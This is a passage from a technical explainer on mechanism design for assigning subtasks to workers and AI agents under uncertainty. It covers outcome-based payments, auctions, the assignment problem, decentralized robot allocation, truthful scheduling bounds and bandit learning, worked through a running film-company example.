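If the delegator can verify costs, it can reimburse them and give each worker a small share of the realised total surplus as a bonus. If the film company offers each contractor 1%, worker 2 gets back its 150 and gains 1.5 if it succeeds or loses 1.5 if it fails. No contractor can raise its bonus by causing a worse assignment. The company keeps 97% of the expected surplus of 120, or 116.4, compared with 100 under the earlier rule. But a contractor with even a slight outside reason to win, such as publicity, would gain more from winning than it would lose in bonus.

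Zhao, Ramchurn and Jennings (2015), in *Efficient Task Collaboration with Execution Uncertainty*, study paying by results when workers' results affect one another. They prove that honesty is an ex-post equilibrium in general if and only if everyone's valuation is *multilinear* in the success probabilities. For example, if a partner succeeds with probability 0.7, the value of the arrangement must equal 0.7 times its value if the partner is sure to succeed plus 0.3 times its value if the partner is sure to fail. The condition holds for workers that care only about averages, but fails for a worker that dislikes uncertainty about its partner in itself.

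### Reports about other workers

The delegator may want contractors to report on each other as well as on themselves. Ramchurn and colleagues show that this gives them a new way to cheat. In their example, a subtask is worth 1, two workers have no costs, and the delegator averages their estimates:

| | Estimate for worker 1 | Estimate for worker 2 |
|---|---|---|
| From worker 1 | 0.6 | 1 |
| From worker 2 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
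| Average | 0.7 | 0.8 |

Worker 2 should win. But if worker 1 reports an estimate of 0 for worker 2, worker 2's average drops to 0.3 and worker 1 wins. The delegator calculates H without worker 1's reports, so H is 0.6, worker 2's estimate of itself. Worker 1 therefore expects a profit of 0.7 − 0.6 = 0.1 if it lies, compared with zero if it reports honestly.

One solution is to pay the losers as well. If the winner succeeds, each loser receives the subtask's value minus both the winner's reported cost and a fixed charge. If the winner fails, each loser pays that cost and the charge. Every worker then has the same stake in the outcome whoever does the work, so none gains by understating a better rival's ability. If workers take each other's estimates at face value, honesty is best for each of them whatever the others report. Otherwise, honesty is only an ex-post equilibrium.

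Paying everyone can be expensive. Suppose all the estimates in the example lie between 0.6 and 0.8. With a charge of 0.6, each of the two workers receives 0.4 after a success and pays 0.6 after a failure, and the delegator expects to pay at most 0.4 in total. If some estimates may be as low as 0.3, the delegator must lower the charge to 0.3 to keep every worker willing to take part. The expected total can then reach 1, although the work is worth only 0.8 on average. The delegator may prefer to keep the higher charge and let the weakest workers leave.

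Ramchurn and colleagues let the delegator combine the estimates in any way. Zhao and colleagues study a more general setting, in which the formula for combining them must be multilinear, as a weighted average is.

### Workers who recruit others

The best worker for a subtask may be unknown to the delegator but known to one of its contractors, who has little reason to introduce a rival. *Task Allocation on Networks with Execution Uncertainty* (Zhang, Zhang and Zhao, 2022) designs payments for this case. The worker who does the subtask receives the realised value minus the best surplus available without that worker. Each person on the chain of introductions leading to the worker receives any increase in surplus that the delegator could have obtained through them without the next person on the chain.

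Suppose the film company knows workers 1 and 3, and only worker 1 knows worker 2. If worker 1 introduces worker 2, worker 2 wins on the usual terms. Worker 1 receives nothing, because the company would have hired worker 3 without the introduction, so making it leaves worker 1 neither better nor worse off.

If the company knows only worker 1, worker 1 could keep quiet about worker 2, win the job and make 50. The mechanism removes that temptation by giving worker 1 the job even if worker 1 introduces worker 2, so the surplus is 50 instead of 120. Zhang and colleagues prove that, in a network, no such mechanism can always find the best worker while also making it each worker's best strategy to report honestly and introduce others, and protecting both sides from expected losses. Their mechanism does not always choose the best worker, but the delegator still expects at least as much as it would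 get from its own contacts alone.

### When the value appears only later

If both sides can see what the images turn out to be worth, the company can use that value in the payment formula. Suppose the images are equally likely to be worth 100 or 500. After a success, worker 2 receives 0 if they are worth 100 and 400 if they are worth 500. After a failure, worker 2 pays 100. Its expected payment is still 170, but the risk is larger.

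If only the company sees the value, it can report 100 when the true value is 500 and save 400. Fixing v in advance prevents this, but then the company may misstate v before the auction. With the reports in the example, it would gain by overstating v. If it announced 400, worker 2 would still win, with a contract that pays 200 for success and charges 200 for failure. The company's expected gain would rise from 100 to 110. Overstating v helps the company here because the runner-up is more reliable than the winner; if the runner-up were less reliable, the company would gain by understating v.

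*Mechanism Design with Interdependent Valuations* (Mezzetti, 2004) shows how to use information that people acquire only after the decision. A working paper on the same idea, *Auction Design with Interdependent Valuations* (2003), gives the example of two firms that could drill for oil on a piece of land. Only firm 1 knows the amount of oil, θ, which is between 0 and 2. The land is worth 2θ to firm 1 and 4θ − 2 to firm 2, so firm 1 should have it if θ is below 1 and firm 2 should have it otherwise.

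No payment based only on firm 1's report can achieve this. Compensation large enough to make firm 1 give up the land when there is a lot of oil would also make it give up the land when there is little. Mezzetti therefore adds a second report. If firm 2 gets the land, it drills and then reports its profit, and firm 1 receives that amount. Firm 1 ends up with 2θ if it keeps the land and 4θ − 2 if it gives it up, so the efficient choice is also the best one for firm 1. Firm 2 has no reason to misreport its profit, because the sum it pays depends on firm 1's original report and not on its own.

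The film company could use the same method through a platform. After the work, the company would report the value, and the platform would pay worker 2 based on that report but charge the company a fixed 170. The company would then have no reason to understate the value. It would have no financial reason to tell the truth either, so the method relies on people being honest when lying brings no benefit. The company and the worker could also agree to overstate the value and share the extra money the platform pays out.

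Honesty is an ex-post equilibrium in Mezzetti's mechanism, so reporting honestly is each participant's best strategy if the others are honest, but not necessarily if they aren't. The mechanism may also have other equilibria, and some participants may refuse to take part. *Efficient Bilateral Trade with Interdependent Values* (Kunimoto and Zhang, 2020) shows that, in an example with one buyer and one seller, a two-stage mechanism of this kind is efficient and truthful but never guarantees that both sides will trade voluntarily.

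### Auctions on price and quality

When a contract can specify quality directly, such as the resolution of the images, the delegator can run a *scoring auction*. The delegator announces how much each level of quality is worth, and each worker offers a quality and a price. An offer's score is the announced value of its quality minus its price, and the highest score wins. *Design Competition Through Multidimensional Auctions* (Che, 1993) analyses these auctions. In the second-score version, the winner only has to match the runner-up's score.

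Suppose standard images are worth 300 and high-resolution images 360. The first contractor can produce them for 150 and 190, and the second for 160 and 250. If the company announces its true values, the second contractor's best score is 300 − 160 = 140. The first contractor wins with high-resolution images and has to match that score, so the company pays it 360 − 140 = 220. The company gains 140 and the first contractor gains 30.

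Che found that a buyer can do better by giving quality less weight in the score than it is worth to the buyer. If the company announces 345 for high resolution, the first contractor still offers it but receives only 205, so the company gains 155. If the company announces only 330, the contractor switches to standard images, the company's gain drops back to 140, and the total surplus falls from 170 to 150. The company also has to stick to the announced rule after it sees the offers, even if it would then prefer to use its true values.

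Porter and colleagues' mechanism is close to a second-score auction in which the quality is the probability of success. The payment has to depend on the result because nobody can check a probability from a single contract.

### Hidden effort

The company may not be able to see how hard a contractor tries. If worker 2 received a fixed 170, it could do nothing and keep the money. Under Porter and colleagues' rule, worker 2 earns 300 more for success than for failure, which is what success is worth to the company. If cutting corners would lower its cost from 150 to 120 but its success probability from 0.9 to 0.75, its expected profit would fall from 20 to 5. The worker therefore makes extra effort whenever that effort raises the company's expected value by more than it costs.

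Porter and colleagues conclude that many of their results also hold when workers can fail deliberately. They do not know how to extend this to subtasks that depend on each other, where a worker may avoid the cost of its later subtasks by failing an early one.

In other settings, the delegator needs one payment to learn what workers are like and another to influence what they do. *Mechanism Design for Task Delegation to Agents with Private Ordering Preferences* (Dobakhshari, Varshney and Gupta, 2019) considers workers who prefer to do tasks in a different order from the one the delegator wants. Technical support staff, for example, may answer the most interesting emails first. The delegator knows neither their preferences nor how much effort it takes them to change. A VCG auction deals only with the preferences, so Dobakhshari and colleagues follow it with a payment based on the order in which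 workers actually did the tasks. They show that the combination gives the best total result if the cost of changing the order is linear.

### Where the assumptions fail

Worker 2 makes 50 if it succeeds but loses 250 if it fails, which is its cost of 150 plus a penalty of 100. Some workers cannot afford that loss. Porter, Ronen and colleagues point out in *Mechanism Design with Execution Uncertainty* (2002), a shorter, early version of the same work, that workers with no costs will always claim certain success if payments are never negative.

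The cost of attempting a subtask works as a partial deposit. If the film company could not collect penalties, worker 1 would still lose 10 on average by claiming certainty, because it would spend 100 for a 50% chance of receiving 180. But if its chance of success were 60%, the same lie would earn it 8 on average. The company cannot solve this by adding 100 to the winner's payment so that failure costs nothing, because winning the subtask would then be valuable in itself and weaker workers would exaggerate to get it. Chen and colleagues suggest that each worker pay into a reserve before bidding, but this excludes good workers who cannot afford the deposit.

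The proof that workers report honestly also assumes that they care only about their average profit. Chen and colleagues consider this reasonable for companies that sell access to AI models, since each query is a small part of their business. In the film example, a contractor with worker 2's contract has a 10% chance of losing money on a single job, but only about a 2% chance of losing money overall on 100 independent jobs. A small firm that wants only one job might refuse the contract or report a higher cost to allow for the risk.

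Workers may also collude against the delegator. If worker 3 agrees to stay away, the best alternative to worker 2 is worker 1, with a surplus of 50. Worker 2's expected profit then rises from 20 to 70, and the two workers can share the extra 50, which comes entirely from the company. The company can cheat too. If it invents a fourth worker with a surplus of 119, worker 2's expected profit drops to 1.

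A worker's true cost is harder to define in a series of auctions, because winning one can mean missing others. Sarne, Hadad and Kraus, in *Auction Equilibrium Strategies for Task Allocation in Uncertain Environments*, study second-price auctions in which the winner is busy for a while and misses later ones. Workers who expect to win at an ordinary price bid their operating cost plus the profit they expect to miss. If worker 2 expected to miss 30 in profit, it would report a cost of 180, its surplus would appear to be 90, and worker 3 would get the images. Bids rise as rivals become busy, because a worker with fewer competitors expects more profit from later auctions.

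Finally, the buyer and the worker may disagree about whether the work succeeded. Chen and colleagues study a buyer whose test of the output makes mistakes. A worker then reports its chance of *passing the test*, because it is paid for passing. Suppose the film company's test accepts all good images but also some failed ones. If it accepts more than about 58% of the failures, worker 1 wins, because it fails most often and so benefits most from a lenient test. When the test accepts 80% of the failures, the company's expected gain falls from 100 to 24.

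Chen and colleagues propose a mechanism that pays workers according to the result of a test of their work, and they prove a limit on how much surplus the test's errors can destroy. The buyer must commit to the test before the bidding, so that it cannot fail good work to avoid paying. The buyer does not expect a loss if the test is strict enough on average or competition is strong enough to outweigh the errors. A worker may also learn something about how hard the task is from a rival's bid. If this could change the worker's estimated chance of passing by at most five percentage points, the worker could gain at most 15 by misreporting on a task worth 300.

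### Do AI models bid strategically?

An AI model may not bid honestly even in an auction that rewards honesty. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) tested two of Meta's older open models in an auction where bidding one's true value is the best strategy. The winning bid was exactly truthful in all 30 trials with Llama 4 Scout, but in only 1 of 30 with Llama 3.1 8B, whose bids ranged from 75 to 100. The misreports did no harm in these trials, since the outcome was efficient every time with both models, but they could matter if the bidders' values were closer together. In the film example, a change of just over 20 in worker 2's reported cost would send the job to worker 3.

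Measurement errors can look like strategic behaviour. In the first run of that experiment, Llama 4 Scout seemed less truthful because the program sometimes recorded a number from the model's reasoning as its bid.

Other studies compare models with people. *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (2025) finds that auction formats differ in the same direction for both. In *Noise, Adaptation, and Strategy* (2025), models acting as sellers in second-price auctions set lower minimum prices than people did and earned more in total. This is weak evidence of strategic skill, because profit in such an auction depends mainly on what the bidders are willing to pay, unless the minimum is far too high.

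How the rules are presented may matter as much as the rules themselves. *Engineering Simplicity* (2026) studies models in sealed second-price auctions and in auctions where the price rises step by step and each bidder decides whether to stay in. Both formats reward the same behaviour, but the rising-price format requires only a series of simple choices. The study also varies the instructions, for example by describing the second price as a "price to win" set by the other bids. It concludes, in its subtitle, that simple interfaces steer the models.

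These experiments show how models act on incentives described in a prompt, but they do not test payments that depend on whether the model completes a subtask. The closest evidence is Barkan and colleagues' experiment with coding contracts, where models mostly chose reasonably given their forecasts of success, but those forecasts were too high. Under Porter and colleagues' rule, such a model would bid sincerely, win too often and lose its owner's money, so the owner would have good reason to correct the forecasts.

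### When payments are pointless

Payments can influence AI workers when different people or firms own them. *IEMAS* (2026) proposes a market in which clients report what a task is worth to them and independently owned agents report their costs. An agent's cost is lower if it has recently processed some of the task's text, and its owner is more likely than the client to know this.

If one party controls all the workers, paying them only moves money between its own accounts. That party can look up prices, measure current load and correct stated confidence using past results. The auctions from Zhou and colleagues and from Alazraki and colleagues are of this type and use bids to collect information. Their rules need to be accurate but do not need to make lying unprofitable.

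Units of the same company can still have different interests. Ramchurn and colleagues imagine the film company growing into several business units that do rendering work for each other. If the company judges each unit by its own profit, a unit may exaggerate to win work, just as an outside contractor would. The company could pay the units by results or stop judging them separately.

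## Assigning many subtasks to workers with limited room

When workers have limited room, the delegator cannot always give each subtask to the best worker for it. Suppose a film needs a trailer and a poster, and Ana and Ben each have time for one of them. The table gives the expected surplus of each pairing.

| | Trailer | Poster |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10 | 9 |
| Ben | 8 | 2 |

A greedy delegator starts with the largest figure and gives Ana the trailer. That leaves the poster for Ben, and the total is 12. Swapping the tasks raises the total to 17, because it loses 1 on Ana's work but gains 6 on Ben's.

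The film company has the same problem if it has two batches of images, worth 300 and 450, and each worker has room for one. Worker 2 is the best choice for either batch, with surpluses of 120 and 255, compared with 100 and 250 for worker 3. Giving worker 2 the 450 batch and worker 3 the 300 batch yields a total surplus of 355, but swapping the batches yields 370. If worker 2 had room for both, the total would be 375, so the company should pay at most 5 for the extra room.

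### The assignment problem

The *assignment problem* is to pair workers with subtasks, one each, so that the total surplus is as high as possible. Trying every pairing quickly becomes impractical, since ten workers and ten subtasks allow 3,628,800 of them. The *Hungarian algorithm* finds the best one much faster. One way to understand it is to imagine a price on each subtask:

1. All prices start at zero. Ana's best option is the trailer, at 10, and so is Ben's, at 8.
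2. Since two workers have the same best option, the algorithm raises its price until one of them would do equally well elsewhere. At a price of 1, Ana's net gain is 9 from either subtask.
3. Ana can now take the poster and Ben the trailer. With more workers, the algorithm repeats these steps until everyone has a different subtask.

The prices also prove that the result is the best possible. After paying the price, Ana can gain at most 9 and Ben at most 7, and the prices add up to 1, so no assignment can be worth more than 17.

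The algorithm's running time grows with the cube of the number of workers, so it takes about eight times as long when the numbers of workers and subtasks both double. If there are more subtasks than workers, imaginary workers with a surplus of zero can again stand for leaving a subtask undone. Inaccurate estimates can lead to a worse assignment, but some error is harmless. The greedy choice would be better only if Ben's true surplus on the trailer were below 3.

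The delegator can treat a worker with room for three subtasks as three identical workers, but only if the worker's total surplus is the sum of the surpluses from each subtask. If doing one subtask makes another easier for the same worker, as when a robot visits two neighbouring sites, the delegator has to compare whole bundles of subtasks. Twenty subtasks form more than a million possible bundles, and finding the best division is NP-hard in general, so no known method is fast in every case. *Varying Bundle Size Reactive Multi-Task Assignment using Selective Cost Estimation* (2026) reduces the computation by searching widely with quick cost estimates and then calculating accurate costs for selected bundles. Each robot calculates its own costs, and a central program chooses bundles that do not overlap.

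### Workers with queues

A good worker may be worth waiting for. Suppose a subtask is worth 100, each hour of delay costs 5, and two workers charge the same. One succeeds 90% of the time but has a queue, and the other succeeds 70% of the time and can start immediately. With a three-hour wait, the better worker has an expected value of 90 − 15 = 75, compared with 70 for the other. Waiting is the better choice if the queue is shorter than four hours.

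If the wait is equally likely to be one hour or seven, the average wait is still four hours and the delegator has no reason to prefer either worker. If the delegator can find out the wait before choosing, it will choose the better worker when the wait is one hour and the free worker when it is seven, for an average of 77.5. Accurate information about the queue is therefore worth 7.5.

The delegator should also count the delay to later subtasks. If the current subtask takes an hour and will hold up two others, choosing the busy worker adds another 10 to the loss. The free worker is then the better choice even with a three-hour wait.

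If the workers are equally good, the delegator can send each subtask to the shortest queue. It should measure queues in hours of work when subtasks differ in length, because three one-hour subtasks take less time than one eight-hour subtask. Checking every queue takes many messages in a large system. The delegator needs fewer messages if it checks two queues at random and sends the subtask to the shorter one.

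Checking a second queue greatly reduces delay. In the standard mathematical model, subtasks arrive at random and their lengths vary widely. Suppose there are many identical workers, each busy 90% of the time, and the average subtask takes an hour of work. If the delegator picks queues at random, a subtask takes ten hours on average from arrival to completion. Checking two queues reduces this to 2.6 hours, and checking three to 2.0.

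Old load reports can make the shortest queue a bad choice. Suppose nine workers have four subtasks each and a tenth has two, and 20 more subtasks arrive before the next report. If the delegator sends them all to the tenth worker, its queue grows to 22, ignoring any work finished in the meantime. If the delegator instead picks two workers at random for each subtask and chooses the one with the shorter queue in the old report, the tenth worker receives about four. Its queue grows to about six, and the others average 5.8.

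A single delegator can also avoid the pile-up by counting the subtasks it has sent each worker since the last report as part of that worker's queue. This works less well when several delegators share the workers and do not know what the others have sent. If the reports are so old that they barely reflect the current queues, it is safer to assign subtasks to the workers in turn.

### Auctions among cooperating robots

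Robots that work for the same owner can divide up their tasks by auction, without needing a central computer to know every robot's costs. In a *sequential single-item auction*, they assign one task per round, where each task is a site to visit. Each robot calculates how much each remaining site would add to the cost of its route, then bids that amount on the site that adds the least. The lowest bidder adds its site to its route before the next round. *Improving Sequential Single-Item Auctions* (Zheng, Koenig and Tovey, 2006) describes this as hillclimbing, because each round adds the site that increases the team's cost the least.

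For example, suppose robot A is at the start of a straight road and robot B is 13 km along it, with sites to visit at 5 km and 7 km. Robot A wins the site at 5 km with a bid of 5. The site at 7 km now adds only 2 km to its route, so it wins that site too, with a bid of 2 against robot B's 6. The team travels 7 km in total. If the robots had bid on both sites from their starting positions, each would have won one and they would have travelled 11 km in total. But the last visit would have come sooner, after 6 km of driving instead of 7, so the bidding rule should depend on whether the team wants to save fuel or time.

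*The Power of Sequential Single-Item Auctions for Agent Coordination* (Koenig, Tovey and colleagues, 2006) reports that, in known terrain, this kind of auction guarantees that the robots' total travel distance is at most a constant multiple of the shortest possible. The auction needs little communication because the robots share only their bids, which they can calculate in parallel.

The auction is still greedy and can make Ana and Ben's mistake. *Agent Coordination with Regret Clearing* (Koenig, Zheng and colleagues, 2008) changes the order of the awards by first assigning the task with the largest gap between the best and second-best bids, since losing the best worker would do the most harm there. The gap is 2 for the trailer and 7 for the poster, so Ana gets the poster first and the total is 17. In experiments with two team objectives, each with and without limits on the robots' capacity,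 this method outperformed the standard auction in three of the four combinations.

Robots spread over a wide area may be unable to hear every bid. Choi, Brunet and How (2009), in *Consensus-Based Decentralized Auctions for Robust Task Allocation*, designed the *consensus-based bundle algorithm* for this situation. It has no auctioneer:

1. Each robot builds an ordered bundle of tasks. It repeatedly adds the task that most increases its own score, leaving out any task for which it knows of a higher bid.
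2. Robots within range of one another compare the highest bids they know of. A robot that has lost a task drops it, along with every task it added afterwards, because its bids on those assumed that it would also do the lost one.
3. The robots repeat both steps until nothing changes.

Choi and colleagues prove that no task ends up in two robots' bundles, and show that this holds even when the robots have inconsistent information or the communication network changes. The algorithm also guarantees at least half the best possible total score, provided that the other tasks in a robot's bundle never increase the amount a task adds to that robot's score.

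Ana and Ben meet this condition. Both would first choose the trailer, and Ana's bid of 10 would beat Ben's 8, so Ben would take the poster. The total of 12 is 71% of the best possible. If Ana's surpluses were 10 for the trailer and 9.9 for the poster, and Ben's were 9.9 and 0, the algorithm would get 10 out of a possible 19.8, which is close to the worst case.

The two sites on the road do not meet the condition, because visiting one reduces the extra travel needed to reach the other. *Grouping Auction-Consensus Algorithm for Decentralized Task Allocation in Multi-Robot Systems* (Rodriguez, Koenig and colleagues, 2026) tested the bundle algorithm on total travel distance, for which its guarantees are much weaker, and compared its results with exact solutions in 4,000 simulated worlds with 5 to 20 robots. The algorithm's median score was 81% to 84% of optimal, which means its routes were about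 19% to 23% longer than necessary.

The paper's own method first groups nearby tasks. A robot can then claim all or part of a group, or take over tasks from another robot. The median rose to about 97%, and the robots reached agreement in the same number of rounds or fewer. However, all the robots in these tests knew about every task and could communicate directly with each other.

Poor communication also makes it harder to decide how far ahead to plan. A long bundle lets a robot plan an efficient route, but more of that plan may be out of date when messages arrive late. *Bundle Length Tradeoffs in Decentralized Multi-Robot Task Allocation Under Degraded Communications* (2026) therefore tests different limits on the number of future tasks, applying each limit to three algorithms. Robots can also send fewer messages. Rodriguez and colleagues cite a version of the bundle algorithm that broadcasts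 only when certain events occur, which reduced communication by 52% without making the assignments worse.

### When self-interested workers must finish soon

A delegator may care most about the *makespan*, the time at which the last worker finishes. If the workers are self-interested and only they know how long each subtask will take them, it is hard to keep the makespan short and also get them to report those times honestly.

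The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism makes honesty the best strategy, but it minimises total working time, which can make the whole job finish much later than necessary. *Sharp Bounds for Truthful-in-Expectation Scheduling* (Li, 2026) gives an example with ten workers and ten subtasks. Worker 1 needs an hour for each subtask, and everyone else needs 1.01 hours. The mechanism gives all ten subtasks to worker 1, who finishes after ten hours. If each worker did one, they would finish in 1.01 hours.

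With n workers, this mechanism never takes more than n times as long as the best schedule. Nisan and Ronen conjectured that no deterministic truthful mechanism can guarantee a better ratio, and *A proof of the Nisan-Ronen conjecture* (Christodoulou, Koutsoupias and Kovács, 2023) proves it. The limit holds even with unlimited computing power, so it comes from the need for honest reports. A delegator that already knows the true times can find the best schedule by trying every possibility, or quickly find one that takes at most twice as long.

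The proof uses a condition that every truthful mechanism must satisfy. If a worker reports shorter times for the subtasks it already gets and longer times for all the others, it must still get the same subtasks. Christodoulou and colleagues consider cases where one central worker shares a different subtask with each of the other n − 1 workers, and nobody else can do those subtasks in a reasonable time. For any mechanism with a better guarantee, they find a case in which the central worker gets all the shared subtasks and takes about n − 1 times as long as the others would if each did one. Adding a subtask that only the central worker can do raises the ratio to n.

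The bound applies to mechanisms that make no random choices. In November 2026, Anastasiadis, Christodoulou and colleagues proved in *Tight bounds for fractional and randomized truthful scheduling* that mechanisms with random choices cannot guarantee an average makespan better than (n + 1)/2 times the optimum. Li proved the same limit, as did Wang, Xu and Zhang (2026) in *Tight Analysis of Randomized Truthful Scheduling*. Li also gives a mechanism that reaches the limit exactly for seven or more workers, so random choices can improve the guarantee for ten workers from 10 to 5.5. For three workers, such as the film company's contractors, the best guarantee is 2.

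The central worker also helps to explain this figure. Suppose every subtask takes an hour for anyone able to do it. The best schedule takes one hour, with the central worker doing only the subtask that nobody else can do. But a mechanism that allocates each shared subtask separately has no way to identify which of the two candidates is the central worker, so it can do no better than choosing at random. The central worker then gets its own subtask and, on average, half of the n − 1 shared ones, which takes (n + 1)/2 hours. The hard part of the proofs was showing that mechanisms that allocate all the subtasks together cannot do better.

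In Li's mechanism, honesty is each worker's best strategy on average over the random choices, but a worker could regret it after a particular draw. Anastasiadis and colleagues give another mechanism in which honesty is best for every draw. Its guarantee is slightly weaker, but it is also close to n/2 when there are many workers.

These limits describe the worst possible set of working times, and a delegator that knows which times are likely can often expect better. *Gaps and Augmentations in Bayesian Scheduling* (Mu'alem, 2026) discusses the rule of giving each subtask to whichever worker is fastest at it. If working times are independent and no worker is faster than the others on average, the expected loss grows much more slowly than the number of workers. Adding workers can reduce the loss further. But Mu'alem also constructs cases with two workers and two subtasks in which, even though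 the delegator knows the odds, any mechanism that makes honesty worthwhile has an average makespan of at least about 4/3 times the optimum.

The problem also disappears if the delegator knows the size of each subtask and the workers differ only in speed. Wang and colleagues note that a truthful mechanism can then find the best schedule. The film company could get closer to this situation by measuring the size of each batch itself and asking its contractors only how fast they work.

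Workers who choose their own subtasks may leave the hard ones undone. Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Efficient Task Allocation*, give an example with two workers and two tasks, one requiring 1 unit of work and the other 10. Both workers choose the small task, no matter how the delegator divides the work when they choose the same one. Gong and colleagues therefore subsidise workers who take on tasks that nobody else has chosen.

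### IEMAS: a market for AI services

*IEMAS* combines predictions and payments with the assignment of requests to AI agents, each of which can handle only a certain number at once. It is a double auction in which clients report values and agents report costs.

A language model can cache its calculations for a text and reuse them, at a lower cost, if the next request starts with the same text. The market's router has no access to the agents' caches, so it compares each new request with the last one the agent received in the same conversation. If the first 800 characters of a 1,000-character request match, the score is 0.8. Sending the conversation to a different agent usually loses the savings from reuse.

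For each pairing of a request with an agent, the router predicts the cost, delay and answer quality. It bases these predictions on the cache score, request length and current load, and updates them after each result. The value of a pairing is a weighted combination of quality and speed, and its surplus is this value minus the predicted cost. The router collects requests for a short time, such as ten milliseconds, discards pairings with a negative surplus, and finds the best assignment for the whole group within the agents' limits.

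Clients pay according to the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves rule, so the router must solve the problem again with each request removed in turn. To keep this manageable, IEMAS divides the agents into specialised hubs. In a simulation with 100 agents and 200 requests, using more hubs greatly reduced calculation time and only slightly reduced the total surplus.

The tests used small open models and compared IEMAS with four trained routers and random choice. The table shows the best competing method separately for each measure. Delay is the time until the first word of the answer.

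| Test | Cache reuse, IEMAS | Best rival | Cost, IEMAS | Best rival | Delay, IEMAS | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA (conversations) | 80.2% | 53.1% | 6.9 | 9.5 | 355 ms | 342 ms |
| QuAC (long contexts) | 63.6% | 48.8% | 15.9 | 15.4 | 162 ms | 189 ms |
| HotpotQA (multi-step questions) | 8.9% | 5.4% | 28.7 | 34.2 | 284 ms | 372 ms |

IEMAS was best on seven of the nine measures. It saved 27% on conversations compared with the cheapest rival, while the reported saving of 35% is relative to a more expensive router. The comparison does not report answer quality separately, so some of the savings could come from choosing cheaper, weaker models. However, IEMAS also had the highest total of client value minus cost after 160 turns of conversation.

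The proof of truthfulness covers only the clients. IEMAS assumes that the agents' costs are accurate, because the router can calculate them from the amount of text processed and the listed prices. The proof does not cover an owner who inflates the listed prices.

### Can language models do the assigning?

A language model that manages other models often has to solve an assignment problem. In *Self-Resource Allocation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Amayuelas, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested six models, all since superseded, by giving them tables of random costs and comparing their answers with the Hungarian algorithm's. Larger models generally did better but cost more to run. Typical errors were giving one worker two subtasks, leaving a subtask without a worker, and inventing a lower cost than the one in the table. The test counted only the best assignment as correct, so it does not show how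 much value the other valid answers lost. A model that can run code can avoid these errors by using the Hungarian algorithm.

Amayuelas and colleagues also tested models in a simulated kitchen, where the workers had to gather ingredients, cook and deliver dishes on time. In one arrangement, an orchestrator chose every worker's actions. In another, a planner wrote a general plan and updated it when an order arrived, was finished or expired, while cheaper models chose their own actions. The table shows the results for six workers, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the orchestrator or planner and Llama 70B as the cheaper model.

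| Arrangement | Orders completed | Cost | Orders per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama workers without a plan | 40 | $26.0 | 1.5 |
| Claude controls every action | 98 | $27.1 | 3.6 |
| Claude plans, Llama workers act | 77 | $15.9 | 4.8 |

The planner was the best value, but the orchestrator completed more orders. If each order had been worth a dollar or more, the orchestrator's 21 extra orders would have justified the additional $11.20. In a similar comparison with GPT-4o in charge, workers following a plan also spent less of their time idle than workers under an orchestrator.

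The planner had trouble identifying the good workers while the kitchen was running. Giving it each model's past success rate increased orders per dollar, especially when some of the workers were weak. Adding workers did not always help, since a team of Llama and Qwen did better than a team that also included the weaker GPT-4o-mini.

### Overload and idle specialists in the logs

To detect overload, the delegator should record when it awards each subtask and when the worker starts and finishes it. If the wait before starting grows but the working time stays the same, the worker has too much to do. If the working time grows, the subtasks may have become harder or the worker slower. Waits rise steeply as a worker gets close to being busy all the time. In the standard single-queue model, a worker who is busy 80% of the time takes five hours on average to return an hour's work, and one who is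 busy 95% of the time takes 20 hours.

Outdated load reports produce a different pattern, in which one worker receives a burst of subtasks right after one report and another worker receives a burst after the next. Individual queues keep overflowing, even though the total work may be well within the team's capacity.

A specialist's idle time matters if suitable subtasks are waiting elsewhere or failing with other workers. The specialist may also be busy with the wrong work, as Ana is when she makes the trailer and leaves the poster to Ben. To find such cases, the delegator needs to record every available worker's estimated surplus and queue each time it awards a subtask. It can then recalculate the best assignment for each group of subtasks that were waiting at the same time and compare its total surplus with that of the actual assignment. Recalculating a whole day at once would exaggerate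 the loss, because the delegator did not know in the morning what would arrive in the afternoon.

A good assignment can leave some workers idle. In Rodriguez and colleagues' simulations, the routes with the shortest total distance left some robots unused because sending them out would have added distance.

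## Learning who is good while the work is being assigned

The delegator sees a result only from the worker who got the subtask. If the delegator always chooses the worker with the highest estimated surplus, it learns nothing more about the others. Trying another worker may waste a subtask, but it may also show that the delegator has been using the wrong worker.

Suppose the film company knows that worker 3 offers a surplus of 100. Its prior for worker 2 is Beta(9, 1), which correctly puts worker 2's success probability at 0.9. The company hires worker 2 for each new batch unless worker 2's estimated surplus falls below 100. If the first batch fails, the estimated success probability drops to 9/11, or about 0.82, the estimated surplus drops to 95, and the company switches to worker 3. It never switches back, because it gets no new results from worker 2. Over a long series of batches, the company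 has about a 32% chance of dropping worker 2 because of bad luck, and it then loses 20 on every later batch.

An overestimate of a worker's ability tends to correct itself, because the worker keeps getting subtasks and its failures lower the estimate. An underestimate can last forever, because the worker may get no subtasks that would raise it. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) attributes the problem to partial feedback, meaning that the delegator sees results only from the workers it chooses. If it saw how every worker would have done on every subtask, it could safely choose whoever looked best.

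### The bandit problem and regret

This is the *multi-armed bandit problem*, named after a gambler who faces several slot machines with unknown payoffs. In the basic version, which Slivkins (2019), in *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits*, sets out, there are K workers and T subtasks. Each worker has a fixed but unknown success probability, and the delegator sees only the chosen worker's result. *Regret* is the value lost compared with always choosing the worker that is best on average:

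regret = T × p* − (p₁ + p₂ + … + p_T),

where p* is the best worker's success probability and p₁ to p_T are those of the workers chosen for each subtask. This counts lost successes, so it assumes that the workers cost the same.

The simplest approach is to try every worker a fixed number of times, then give all the remaining subtasks to the one with the most successes. Suppose two workers succeed with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.7, and there are 200 equal subtasks. Each subtask given to the weaker worker loses 0.2 successes on average. After five trials each, the weaker worker is ahead 10.1% of the time and tied 24.1% of the time. If the delegator breaks ties with a coin toss, it chooses the weaker worker 22.1% of the time.

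| Trials of each worker | Lost during trials | Chance of choosing wrongly | Subtasks left | Lost afterwards | Total regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.0 | 22.1% | 190 | 8.4 | 9.4 |
| 20 | 4.0 | 5.3% | 160 | 1.7 | 5.7 |

Twenty trials per worker are better than five here, and 15 would do almost as well, with a regret of 5.8. If each success is worth 300, the difference between five and 20 trials is about 1,100. The best number of trials depends on how many subtasks there are. With 50 subtasks, the regret is 2.8 for five trials per worker and 4.1 for 20. With 2,000 subtasks, it is 89 for five and 25 for 20.

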